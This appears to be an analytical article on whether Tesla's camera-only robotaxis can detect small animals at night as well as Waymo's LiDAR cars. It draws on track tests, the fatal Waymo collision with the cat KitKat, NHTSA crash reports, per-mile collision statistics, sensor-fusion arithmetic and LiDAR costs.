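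AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, published more detailed results in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* in October 2025. Testers drove four cars without LiDAR at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road at walking pace. At night they used low beams, with no street lighting. When a car sounded its warning, the driver released the accelerator but did not brake.

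| Car | Avoided by day | Avoided at night | Avoided at night, reflective clothing | Average warning distance, day | Average warning distance, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 22.0 m | 22.3 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m |
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 18.0 m | 9.5 m, no warning in 2 runs |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 18.5 m | 10.8 m, no warning in 1 run |

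The warning distances are for ordinary clothing. When AAA ran the same night test in 2019, earlier versions of all four models hit the dummy every time. The 2025 cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

The Tesla warned of the dummy at almost the same distance by day and at night. Its collisions came from braking late or not at all. At night it applied the brakes only about 3 metres from the dummy on average, after the driver had released the accelerator and the car had begun to slow down. By day it didn't apply them. Emergency braking is a last resort, and Tesla's driving software would presumably slow down sooner.

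The Accord's results show that making a pedestrian more visible doesn't guarantee detection. Reflective clothing makes a person much brighter in headlights, yet the Accord failed to detect the dummy in all five night runs in which the dummy wore it. The Accord and the Camry both combine a camera with radar, so the difference in their results must come from how good the sensors are and how the software uses them.

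AAA's results are good evidence that a camera-only Tesla can detect an adult on an unlit road in time to stop from 25 mph, which takes about 15 metres. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect a kitten in time. The dummy was 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide, about 30 times the area of the kitten, so a kitten would have to be within about 5 metres to look as large to the camera as the dummy did at 25 metres. The Tesla may have detected the dummy well before it warned the driver, so these figures don't show how far away it can detect something.

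### Tesla and LiDAR cars on the same road

A Chinese test of 36 cars in July 2025 included an animal. TechNode (2025) reports that the state broadcaster CCTV ran the test with Dongchedi, a car-services platform backed by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Neither has an obvious reason to favour an American carmaker. The testers closed a motorway and put driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's FSD, through six dangerous situations.

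Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that the Tesla Model 3 and Model X had the best results, each passing five of the six situations. In one situation, a dummy boar ran across the road, and only the Model X avoided it. The Model 3 recognised the boar but didn't slow down enough. A boar is far larger than a cat, however. Electrek also describes two of the other situations as night tests, but not this one.

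In the night tests, the cars had to avoid a lorry parked partly in their lane beside roadworks and an unlit car standing across two lanes. According to iChongqing, 47 per cent of the cars passed the lorry test. A Leapmotor C10 with LiDAR drove straight into the back of the lorry. Its LiDAR almost certainly returned plenty of points from something that large, so the fault was probably in how the software processed them.

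In a second test, on city streets, the Model X passed eight of nine situations and the Model 3 passed five. The situations included pedestrians and people on two-wheelers, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. Of the cars tested, 58 per cent stopped for a child who ran into the road.

Each car had only one attempt at each situation, so luck could have decided many of the results. The two Teslas carried the same system but failed different motorway tests. Tesla had also been developing driver assistance for longer than many of its Chinese rivals, so the ranking reflects more than the choice of sensors. Still, the results suggest that adding LiDAR isn't enough on its own to make a car safer at night. They don't show how Tesla's Austin cars perform, since the Chinese tests took place more than a year before version 15 of the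 driving software and used a system that relies on an attentive driver.

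## What do the two companies' records of hitting animals show?

Track tests use dummies, but both companies' cars have hit real animals. In the best-documented case, a Waymo with LiDAR killed a cat late at night while pulling away from the kerb.

### How did a Waymo kill KitKat?

KitKat was a nine-year-old tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a liquor store on 16th Street in San Francisco. At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped outside to pick up passengers. Two people leaving a nearby bar told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked under it. The car pulled away as he was heading for the pavement, and its right rear tyre ran over the back of his body. He crawled off the road and died that night.

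Three days later, Waymo confirmed that its car had hit KitKat but said he "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". In December the store's owner released security footage that contradicts this. According to Mission Local, KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved. A woman crouched by the tyre and tried to get him out. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off. Waymo then said it had not mentioned the woman because it didn't want her to feel blamed, which doesn't explain why it said the cat had darted under the car.

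Neighbours built a memorial of candles, flowers and cat food outside the shop. A city supervisor called for robotaxi reform, and KQED reports that the death became a rallying point for some public transport advocates. According to The Independent, someone complained anonymously to the city that Waymos should not be driving there unless they could "spot small animals in the dark". Critics made the same complaint about Tesla a year later.

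Darkness is the least likely cause. LiDAR doesn't need light, and it should pick up plenty of points from a cat sitting a few metres in front of the car. If KitKat sat right against the bumper, the sensors may have had a poor view of him, but the witnesses did not say how close he was. Once he was underneath, the sensors couldn't detect him, so the software had to keep track of him from earlier detections.

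Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymos lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. Her further claim that self-driving cars "don't have a memory" is too broad, because tracking software commonly estimates a hidden object's position for at least a short time. Waymo has not said how long its software does this, and it did not respond to a request for the car's own video. That video could show whether the car detected KitKat and then lost track of him, or never detected him.

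The woman crouching beside the car's wheel was another clue that the cat was there. The car presumably detected her, since it waited until she had stepped back, but its software did not infer why she was crouching. A taxi driver might also have missed the cat, but could have asked her what she was doing.

KitKat's death is therefore weak evidence about cameras and LiDAR. A Tesla has no sensor under the car either, and would have needed the same memory or the same inference about the woman. The death does disprove the claim that LiDAR spares Waymo any trouble with cats, which Developpez.com made in a headline about Musk's remark.

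### Which other animals have Waymos hit?

An earlier collision in San Francisco, in May 2023, killed a small dog, according to Guzman's *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (2023). Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* cites a San Francisco Chronicle count of at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of them fatal.

The article is mainly about a small, unleashed dog that a Waymo hit in San Francisco on 30 November 2025, about a month after KitKat's death. The dog suffered severe pelvic injuries and its family had it put down. A passenger wrote on Reddit that a human driver might not have avoided the dog either, but would have responded differently to a bump and a car full of screaming people.

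NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. Based on those reports, Ghanamma gives a count of at least nine Waymo collisions with animals between July 2025 and July 2026. Waymo described six of the animals as domestic. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* reproduces only the reports that match its lists of known robotaxis, so it may be incomplete. The table shows seven of Waymo's reports from that site, along with KitKat's case. An eighth Waymo report on the site, submitted in November 2025 for a collision with an animal at 11:40 pm, is probably the one about KitKat.

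| Date | Place | Time | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Austin | 2:45 am | 16 mph | Domestic animal came out from in front of a parked car |
| September 2025 | Austin | 11:34 pm | 26 mph | Domestic animal came out from behind a parked car |
| October 2025 | San Francisco | 11:40 pm | Pulling away | KitKat was under the car |
| November 2025 | San Francisco | 8:17 pm | 20 mph | Domestic animal was in the car's lane; almost certainly the dog of 30 November |
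| January 2026 | Del Valle, near Austin | 3:02 am | 49 mph | Raccoon ran into the road; the car slowed |
| May 2026 | Burlingame, near San Francisco | 1:03 am | 48 mph | Deer ran into the road |
| May 2026 | Los Angeles | 1:15 pm | 28 mph | Domestic animal ran into the road; the car slowed |
| June 2026 | San Francisco | 11:18 pm | 16 mph | Dog came out from between parked cars; the car slowed |

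In six of the eight cases, Waymo says the animal ran into the road or came out from beside a parked car. Even at 16 mph, a car that responds in half a second needs about 7 metres to stop, so no sensor would help if the animal appeared closer than that. In three cases Waymo says the car slowed first, which means it had detected something. The November collision with the dog looks more like a failure to detect, because Waymo doesn't mention braking or anything that hid the dog. But Waymo wrote all these accounts, and its first statement about KitKat was wrong about how the animal had moved.

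Seven of the eight collisions happened after dark, six of them between 11:18 pm and 3:02 am. That period is about a sixth of the day and presumably includes less than a sixth of Waymo's driving, so the cluster is unlikely to be chance. Quieter streets may explain it, if they bring out more animals or let the cars drive faster.

The cluster gives some support to Musk's explanation for the short hours. When he wrote about kittens, Tesla's Austin service was closing at 11 pm, just before the period in which Waymo's cars had hit most of these animals. A car driving at midnight may have been more likely to hit a cat than one driving at 10 pm, even though the sky was no darker.

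All eight cars were Jaguar I-PACEs, which carry Waymo's fifth-generation sensors, so these collisions provide no evidence about its newer, sixth-generation LiDAR and cameras.

Avoiding an animal can also cause a crash. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo slowed and moved over for a dog, according to another report on Platform Aeronaut. It collided with a car that had been travelling behind it, and someone went to hospital with minor injuries. A robotaxi that braked for everything that might be a kitten would risk such crashes more often.

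### What happened when a Tesla hit a dog?

Tesla has reported one collision between a Robotaxi and an animal. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Model Y was approaching a green light in Austin in September 2025 when a dog ran into the junction from the right. The car, which was in the centre lane with a safety monitor but no passengers, slowed and steered left, but the dog kept coming and hit the bottom of the front right bumper. The recorded speed was 27 mph.

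The impact pushed the dog into the path of a van. The dog reappeared behind the van, ran away from the street, then turned and ran back towards it. 凤凰网 described the dog as apparently unhurt in its coverage of Musk's remark. Tesla's account shows only that the dog could still run, and Tesla didn't say whether anyone examined it.

The Tesla detected the dog and tried to avoid it, much as the Waymo did with the animal in Los Angeles. The collision is the only one with an animal in Tesla's Robotaxi record, and it happened in daylight, at 1:08 pm, so it provides no evidence about whether Tesla's cameras can detect animals at night.

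Ghanamma's count includes no other Tesla Robotaxi collision with an animal up to July 2026, and no later one appears to have become public by early December. The driverless cars have a short record, since they started regular evening service in Austin only in May 2026.

### Which collisions must the companies report?

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact, with another road user or with property, that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death.

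For a car with an automated driving system (Level 3 or above), the company must report a crash within five days if any of the following happens:

- someone dies or goes to hospital
- a vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deploys
- a vehicle needs towing

"Vulnerable road user" covers only people. The company has until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes. It must report them if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the damage is likely to be lower but the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or an object.

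The order has no separate rule for animals, although the reporting form lets a company select "animal" as what the car hit. Waymo reported the injured animal in Austin in September 2025 under the rule for less serious crashes, and Platform Aeronaut's copy lists the severity as property damage. A pet is legally its owner's property, but a stray kitten may have no owner. If a car kills one and isn't damaged, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

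The company also has to know about a collision to report it. Under the order, information from any source counts, including customers and the press. In KitKat's case, there were witnesses, a camera and neighbours who knew him. A kitten hit on an empty street at 1 am probably has none of these. If the software failed to detect the kitten, it may also fail to recognise the small bump. The reports are therefore most likely to miss the kind of collision Musk was worried about.

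The reporting rules are looser for Level 2 systems, in which a human driver remains responsible. A company must report a crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys or a vulnerable road user is hit. NHTSA's data therefore omits most collisions between cats and owners' Teslas running FSD (Supervised). The same applies to Tesla's Bay Area rides, which have a driver at the wheel.

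Even when a company reports a crash, it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written account of what happened. Tesla at first withheld these written accounts. It released the one about the dog in March 2026, six months after the collision. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a criticism, made shortly before that release, that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to systematically hide crash details.

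Tesla has also been slow to report some crashes. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told the company that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, and that it was investigating whether Tesla had complied with the order. A low recent count for Tesla could therefore still rise.

### How many animals does each company hit per mile?

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, so the agency's counts are not adjusted for mileage. Calculating crashes per mile requires mileage figures from another source.

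Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 96 million a year earlier. Over that year's roughly 175 million miles, it reported roughly nine collisions with animals, or about one every 19 million miles. The collision count may include July 2026, but one extra month would make little difference.

Tesla's mileage is much less clear. Electrek reports that the Austin service covered 250,000 miles between late June and early November 2025. DSHR's Blog quotes an estimate of about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, based on a Tesla figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. The Austin cars could hardly have driven the extra 450,000 miles in less than a month, so the larger figures probably include the Bay Area, where collisions with animals mostly don't have to be reported.

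People also cite a figure of 380,000 miles for Tesla by July 2026. This is lower than the total for November 2025, so it can't cover the whole service. It probably covers only driverless miles, which would be consistent with the two million driverless miles Tesla had reached by the end of September.

With so few collisions, luck has a large effect on the rates. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of collisions over some distance is λ, the chance of having none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3. If a company has had no collisions in n miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is therefore about 3/n collisions per mile. If it has had one, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.03 to 5.6.

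| Service | Reported collisions | Miles | Collisions per million miles | 95% range or upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, July 2025 to June 2026 | 9 | 175 million | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Tesla in Austin with monitors, to early November 2025 | 1 | 250,000 | 4 | 0.1 to 22 |
| Tesla, broader estimate, to mid-January 2026 | 1 | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.03 to 7 |
| Tesla driverless, to July 2026 | 0 | 380,000 | 0 | below 8 |

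Tesla's rate looks far higher than Waymo's in the second and third rows, but it is based on a single collision, with a dog. The rate in the second row is also inflated because it covers a short period that happens to include the collision. If Tesla's cars hit animals as often as Waymo's, the chance of at least one collision in 800,000 miles would be about 4 per cent. That would normally count as modest evidence that Tesla's rate is higher.

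The evidence is weaker if the comparison uses only Austin, where Waymo reported at least three collisions during the year, counting the raccoon in Del Valle. Waymo averaged about 406,000 miles a week in the city in spring 2026. Even if it had driven that much all year, it would have covered 21 million miles, or at least one collision per 7 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in 800,000 miles is about 11 per cent. Austin may have more animals on its roads, or the three collisions may have been bad luck.

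Tesla's driverless record cannot show that it does better either. At Waymo's national rate, two million miles would produce an average of 0.1 reported collisions, so Tesla would be expected to have none. Tesla would need about 58 million driverless miles without hitting an animal to show with reasonable confidence that its rate was below Waymo's. At 558,000 miles a week, its highest weekly total so far, that would take two years.

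Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers". According to Ghanamma, he also said that they "run over a lot of pets", but allowed that Waymo might have made some improvements. Waymo has reported hitting more pets than Tesla has, but its cars drive much further, and Tesla's reported rate is no lower.

A comparison with human drivers would be more useful, but there is little data. Newswav cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if the estimate covers the United States, drivers hit one cat roughly every 600,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have hit about 300 cats in 175 million miles, but the company reported hitting only six domestic animals of any kind. The gap could mean that the cars are far better than people at avoiding cats, that most collisions go unreported, or that the estimate is much too high.

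### Do the overall safety records help?

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest comparison with human drivers. Independent researchers also find that Waymo does better than people, but by a smaller margin and across a wider range of crashes. IIHS, the insurers' institute, had to clean the data first because people fail to report about half of their crashes, while robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the size of the reduction and notes an exception in Austin.

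Tesla's record is shorter and looks worse. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* covers crashes up to January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. DSHR's Blog gives an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles. TechSpot's figure for human drivers, adjusted for crashes not reported to police, is one every 200,000 miles. Tesla's cars had safety monitors for almost all of that time, which should have reduced the number of crashes. But the comparison exaggerates how much worse Tesla is, because companies have to report very minor impacts. In Waymo's own data, 43 per cent of reported crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, and few human drivers would report those.

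Most crashes in both records involve other vehicles, people or fixed objects, which are much larger than a kitten and often have lights. Serious crashes, where Waymo's advantage is greatest, are those that badly injure people, so hitting a cat rarely counts as one. A company could greatly reduce serious crashes by keeping to speed limits and stopping at red lights, without getting any better at detecting small animals.

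The totals also combine day and night driving, and the two companies differ in experience, software, maps and operating areas as well as sensors. To isolate the effect of LiDAR, researchers would need to run the same cars on the same streets at night with the LiDAR on and off, and count how often the cars failed to detect an animal in time. Neither company has published such a test.

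## Why does Tesla leave LiDAR out, and do its reasons hold?

Without such a test, both sides rely on argument. Musk has given three main reasons for leaving LiDAR out: it costs too much, a car with good cameras doesn't need it, and sensors that disagree make a car less safe. The cost argument has weakened greatly since he first made it. The other two are harder to judge, partly because most of the people arguing about them sell either camera-only cars or cars with LiDAR.

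### How Musk's reasons have changed

Musk doubted the need for LiDAR as early as 2013, according to *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025), an article by the venture capital firm Contrary Research. On an earnings call in February 2018, Musk called LiDAR "a crutch" that would lead companies to "a local maximum", the transport journalist Hawkins reported. Musk allowed that he might be wrong and "look like a fool". Tesla's cars still had radar and ultrasonic sensors at the time, so he was not yet arguing for cameras alone.

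"Local maximum" is a term from mathematics. A walker who only goes uphill may end up on top of a small hill, and must go down before climbing the mountain next to it. Musk meant that LiDAR would quickly give a company a car that works in a few places, but that the company would then have to start again, because driving everywhere would still require software that understands images.

Musk made the "fool's errand" remark on 22 April 2019 at Autonomy Day, an event for investors. Miller quotes him comparing LiDAR units to "a whole bunch of expensive appendixes". He also predicted that other carmakers would eventually drop the technology, according to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), a report on the news site Optics.org. In February 2022 he called LiDAR a "seductive local maximum". He objected to using it on roads because, he argued, they are built for eyes and brains. Benzinga's *Lidar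 Vs. Cameras In EVs* notes that he did not object to it elsewhere, since his rocket company SpaceX had designed its own LiDAR for docking with the International Space Station.

In an August 2025 reply to Uber's chief executive, reproduced by Stocktwits, Musk wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor wins when they disagree. He added that Tesla had turned off its own radars to make its cars safer. This is a stronger claim than calling LiDAR an unnecessary expense, because if LiDAR makes a car less safe, Tesla should leave it out even if it were free.

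The new claim is hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier view, reported by Electrek, that high-resolution radar would do better than cameras alone. Miller writes that Tesla quietly put such a radar into its newer hardware in late 2023. But Musk said in his 2025 post that the radars were turned off, and according to other accounts, the Robotaxis use only cameras.

Musk also wrote that contention was the reason Waymos "can't drive on highways". Three months later, on 12 November 2025, Waymo began carrying selected passengers on freeways, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). Its cars still combined cameras, LiDAR and radar. Waymo may have needed extra work to make the sensors agree at high speed, but contention didn't stop its cars from driving on freeways.

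### Could a second sensor make a car less safe?

Musk's argument is strongest for a coarse sensor that is often wrong. Suppose an old car radar detects something large and stationary ahead while the camera shows a clear road. The object could be a lorry or a bridge. If the car acts on the radar reading, it will sometimes brake hard for a bridge, which drivers call phantom braking. If it relies on the camera instead, the radar doesn't help when the object is a lorry.

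Two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, show how a second sensor can fail to help. In each, a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a white lorry crossing the highway. According to Miller, federal investigators found that the vision systems had failed to detect the white trailer against a bright sky. Both cars were built before Tesla removed radar, which presumably received an echo from the trailer, but neither car avoided it.

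Extra sensors also take work. Engineers have to align each one with the cameras, match the timing of its readings, keep it clean and collect training data for it. Tesla's customers supply a vast amount of camera data but no LiDAR data, so adding LiDAR would lose Tesla part of its main advantage. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker that dropped LiDAR, gave a similar reason. *Rivian Says Not To Rule Out Lidar In Future Models* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes XPeng's claim that LiDAR data "can't contribute to the AI system" it trains.

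A network can also learn to rely on the wrong sensor. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, warned at Autonomy Day that LiDAR "gives a false sense of progress". The best published evidence for sensor contention is the *UP-Fuse* experiment, in which adding cameras to LiDAR made most of the models worse at night. However, Musk fears the reverse, that adding LiDAR would make a camera system worse.

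Removing radar and LiDAR doesn't eliminate disagreement between sensors. A Tesla has eight cameras with overlapping views, and one may face the sun while its neighbour doesn't, so Tesla's software already has to weigh each camera's readings. Removing the other sensors also doesn't rule out needless stops. Popa mentions two Model 3s that came to a complete stop in American traffic lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both crashes were fatal. He gives no cause, so the stops may not have been phantom braking, but radar or LiDAR is unlikely to have caused them because Tesla had already abandoned both.

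### How can software weigh readings that disagree?

Musk's question about which sensor wins doesn't fit Waymo's software, which combines data from each kind of sensor into a single estimate instead of picking one. Dolgov explained the process in March 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. A separate encoder, a neural network that converts raw readings into a more useful form, handles each kind of data. The system then combines the results, rather than forming a separate view of the road from each kind of sensor and comparing them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this step as also combining readings over time, so a brief disagreement between sensors need not determine the estimate.

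RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Rivian, thinks the objection comes from an earlier generation of software. Stumpf quotes him as saying that fusion was more complex when engineers wrote the driving rules by hand, because the car combined its sensors' readings later in the process. A neural network can take in all the readings at the start and learn from examples how much weight to give each one.

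A simple calculation shows how a car can use two conflicting readings without declaring either the winner. It starts with the odds that an animal is ahead before the car looks, then multiplies them by a factor for each reading:

new odds = starting odds × camera factor × LiDAR factor

Each factor is the chance of getting that reading when an animal is there, divided by the chance of getting it when the road is empty. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the starting odds of an animal being there are 1 to 1,000. The camera detects nothing, but on this dark street it misses half of all small animals, so its reading only halves the odds, to 1 to 2,000. The LiDAR returns a cluster of points that is 5,000 times as likely with an animal there as without one. The odds become 5,000 to 2,000, or 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71 per cent.

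With LiDAR alone, the probability would have been 83 per cent. The camera's failure to detect anything rightly lowers that figure a little but doesn't cancel the LiDAR's evidence. With the camera alone, the probability would have been 0.05 per cent, and the car would have driven on.

In good daylight the same disagreement leads to a different answer. If the camera misses only one animal in a thousand, its failure to detect one divides the odds of an animal being there by about 1,000. The odds are then 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so the LiDAR points are probably a plastic bag or spray. How much weight each sensor should get depends on the conditions, and the software can learn this from examples in both daylight and darkness.

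The car doesn't have to be certain to act. If hitting an animal is 20 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the odds that an animal is there are better than 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. A few points from a distant kitten are much weaker evidence than the 5,000 in the example. If they multiply the odds by only 100, the odds are exactly at that 1 to 20 threshold, and the car can ease off and collect more readings.

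Multiplying the factors is correct only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently and the software uses accurate estimates of how reliable each one is. If its estimate is that the camera misses one animal in a thousand at night, but the camera really misses half, the software will wrongly reject the LiDAR points. Contention of this kind is realistic, but better training and testing can reduce it.

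Simple rules show the trade-off between misses and false alarms more clearly. Suppose the camera misses 10 per cent of animals and raises 10 false alarms in 10,000 miles, while the LiDAR misses 5 per cent and raises 5 false alarms over the same distance.

| Rule for braking | Animals missed | False alarms in 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 10 |
| LiDAR alone | 5% | 5 |
| Either sensor detects something | 0.5% | up to 15 |
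| Both sensors detect something | 14.5% | close to 0 |

These figures also assume independent errors. Braking when either sensor detects something cuts misses to a twentieth of the camera's, but it adds together both sensors' false alarms, so Musk is right that an extra sensor can cause more phantom braking. Braking only when both sensors agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses more animals than it would with the camera alone. A system that considers how strong each reading is can do better than either rule, because it can brake for a single strong reading and ignore a single weak one.

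In practice the sensors also fail together. A parked car hides a kitten from both the camera and the LiDAR, and dense fog weakens both. Suppose both miss the animal for such reasons in 2 per cent of cases, and in the rest the camera misses 10 per cent and the LiDAR 5 per cent, independently. The car then misses about 2.5 per cent of animals, compared with 0.5 per cent if the failures were always independent. That is still far fewer than the 11.8 per cent the camera would miss alone.

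If better software cut the camera's own misses from 10 per cent to 1, the camera alone would miss 3 per cent of animals. Adding LiDAR would lower that to 2 per cent, because the shared failures would remain whichever sensors the car had. LiDAR therefore adds less as cameras improve, and Tesla's bet on cameras alone makes sense if it can get the camera's own misses that low in the dark.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera-based driver assistance to dozens of carmakers, tries to keep the errors independent. Miller says its robotaxi platform runs two systems in parallel, one that can drive with cameras alone and one that can drive with LiDAR and radar alone. A fault in one is then less likely to affect the other. But the car needs a rule for when the two disagree, so Musk's question applies better to this design than to Waymo's.

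### Does LiDAR still cost too much?

Cost was a good reason when Musk first gave it. Miller reports that an early LiDAR for cars, Velodyne's HDL-64E, cost more than $75,000 in 2007. Boss, the car that won a driverless-car race in a mock city that year, carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors. By 2019 a Waymo might still have had more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car.

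| Date | Price of one LiDAR unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | more than $75,000 (Velodyne) | Miller |
| 2020 | about $500 at production volumes (Velodyne) | Miller |
| June 2025 | about $200 (Hesai) | Contrary Research |
| October 2025 | "a couple of hundred bucks" (Scaringe) | Stumpf |

The price of LiDAR fell by more than 99 per cent between 2007 and 2020, although the cheap units were a different product from the expensive one. CleanTechnica's *Rivian R2 Extra Features, Other Variants, and In-House Lidar?* (May 2026) still put Chinese units in the low hundreds of dollars. Potter cites Rivian's figure of "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle to argue against Musk.

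Scaringe's figure is useful, but it is the price of a single sensor, and Rivian did not disclose what it pays for the one in its R2 car when a reporter asked, according to Self Driving Cars 360. Rivian also plans to sell cars with LiDAR and is considering a joint venture to make the sensors, so Scaringe has reason to describe them as cheap. But other buyers' prices are similar, and he would gain little by being wrong about a cost his own company has to bear.

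A robotaxi needs several LiDAR units to detect objects on every side, and Waymo designs its own. Contrary Research cites a 2024 estimate of $12,700 for the sensors on Waymo's previous generation of cars, compared with $400 for Tesla's. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the new generation costs a fraction of the old one, about as much as an elaborate driver-assistance system, but gave no price.

Even the old cost difference of $12,300 is small when spread over a taxi's mileage. A car that drives 210 miles a day, as Tesla's Austin cars would if there were 300 of them, covers about 380,000 miles in five years. The extra sensors would cost about 3 cents a mile, before maintenance. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) puts Tesla's cost advantage for the whole car at around $20,000, without naming a source. That would be about 5 cents a mile, which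 matters in a price war but is unlikely to decide whether a robotaxi service survives.

Cost matters more for the cars Tesla sells to the public. It delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so a $300 sensor on each would cost nearly half a billion dollars a year. Many buyers never pay for FSD. Musk also likes to remove parts on principle, and Miller quotes his maxim that "the best part is no part".

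Tesla also has reason to resist LiDAR because of the cars it has already sold. Since 2016, it has fitted its cars with cameras and computers intended for self-driving. It has also promised free computer upgrades to FSD buyers whose older hardware may not be good enough. Fitting LiDAR to those cars would be much harder than replacing a computer. If Tesla conceded that self-driving needs LiDAR, many owners could reasonably complain that their cars lack the hardware for a feature they paid for.

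The computer may cost more than the sensors. The forum user DuoRivian quotes Scaringe as saying in a video that cameras and radars cost tens of dollars each and LiDAR hundreds, while the computer costs far more than all of them. Tesla needs a powerful computer with or without LiDAR, so leaving LiDAR out saves a smaller share of the total than it once did.

### Which carmakers have chosen LiDAR?

Musk's 2019 prediction that other carmakers would drop LiDAR has mostly not come true. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Doesn’t Need Lidar* (2025) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Hesai agreed to supply sensors for more than ten models from BYD, one of Tesla's largest rivals. In the United States, the Lucid Air has LiDAR, and General Motors is planning cars with it, according to The Autopian's *Tesla's Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What's Most Important*. Rivian announced in December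 2025 that it would add LiDAR to future versions of the R2, and one of its executives told Fortune (2025) that this was partly because the cost had improved. The R2 went on sale without LiDAR, and InsideEVs reported that the version with it was due in late 2026.

XPeng is the clearest example of a carmaker that dropped LiDAR. Mobileye also stopped making its own LiDAR in late 2024, but it did not reject the technology. Contrary Research quotes the company as saying it stopped partly because other suppliers had cut their prices more than expected.

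These choices show that LiDAR has become affordable, but they are weak evidence that self-driving requires it. Most of these cars need a driver to supervise them, and a carmaker may add a sensor because it appeals to buyers. In the Chinese motorway test of July 2025, a car with LiDAR still drove into the back of a lorry.

Mobileye's robotaxi is better evidence. The company built its business on cameras and would save money if they were enough, but it adds LiDAR and radar when no one is driving. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to drive from video, as Tesla does, but Miller reports that its cars sometimes use radar. So a company can believe in cameras and large neural networks without deciding that other sensors do harm.

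### If people can drive with their eyes, are cameras enough?

Tesla's most basic argument is that people drive without LiDAR. Karpathy told the Autonomy Day audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers out of" their eyes. Finviz quotes Musk making the same argument on the fourth-quarter 2024 earnings call, where he described cameras and neural networks as the digital equivalent of eyes and a brain. Karpathy also said that people designed signs, signals and lane markings to be seen, so a self-driving car has to understand images whatever other sensors it carries.

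Dolgov accepts part of this. In an August 2026 talk, he called human driving a "proof of existence" for driving with eyes alone, and said cameras were a reasonable choice for approximately matching people. Human driving proves that visible light contains enough information for a brain to drive at about a human level, but not that a car's computer can use that information as well as a brain can, or that human-level driving is good enough.

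Miller makes both objections. People also hear sirens, feel the car lose its grip and read other drivers' faces and gestures. They still drive badly, and about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. Miller once worked for another Alphabet company, Sidewalk Labs, but readers don't have to trust him to accept these points. Some of them also support Tesla's case, since a car can carry microphones and motion sensors without LiDAR and never gets tired or drunk.

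The argument from human vision is weakest for the problem Musk named in October. People often fail to see a grey kitten on a dark road, so their driving doesn't prove that a camera can detect one in time. Tesla's cameras have to do better than human eyes to solve that problem.

Musk's answer is better software. Tesla can collect unusual scenes from its customers' cars, add them to the training data and send the improved network back to the fleet. Miller reports that by 2019 Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. More data helps with rare objects that the camera captures but the network doesn't recognise, which may include a kitten that looks like a tar seam. It doesn't help when the light from the kitten doesn't stand out from the noise in the image.

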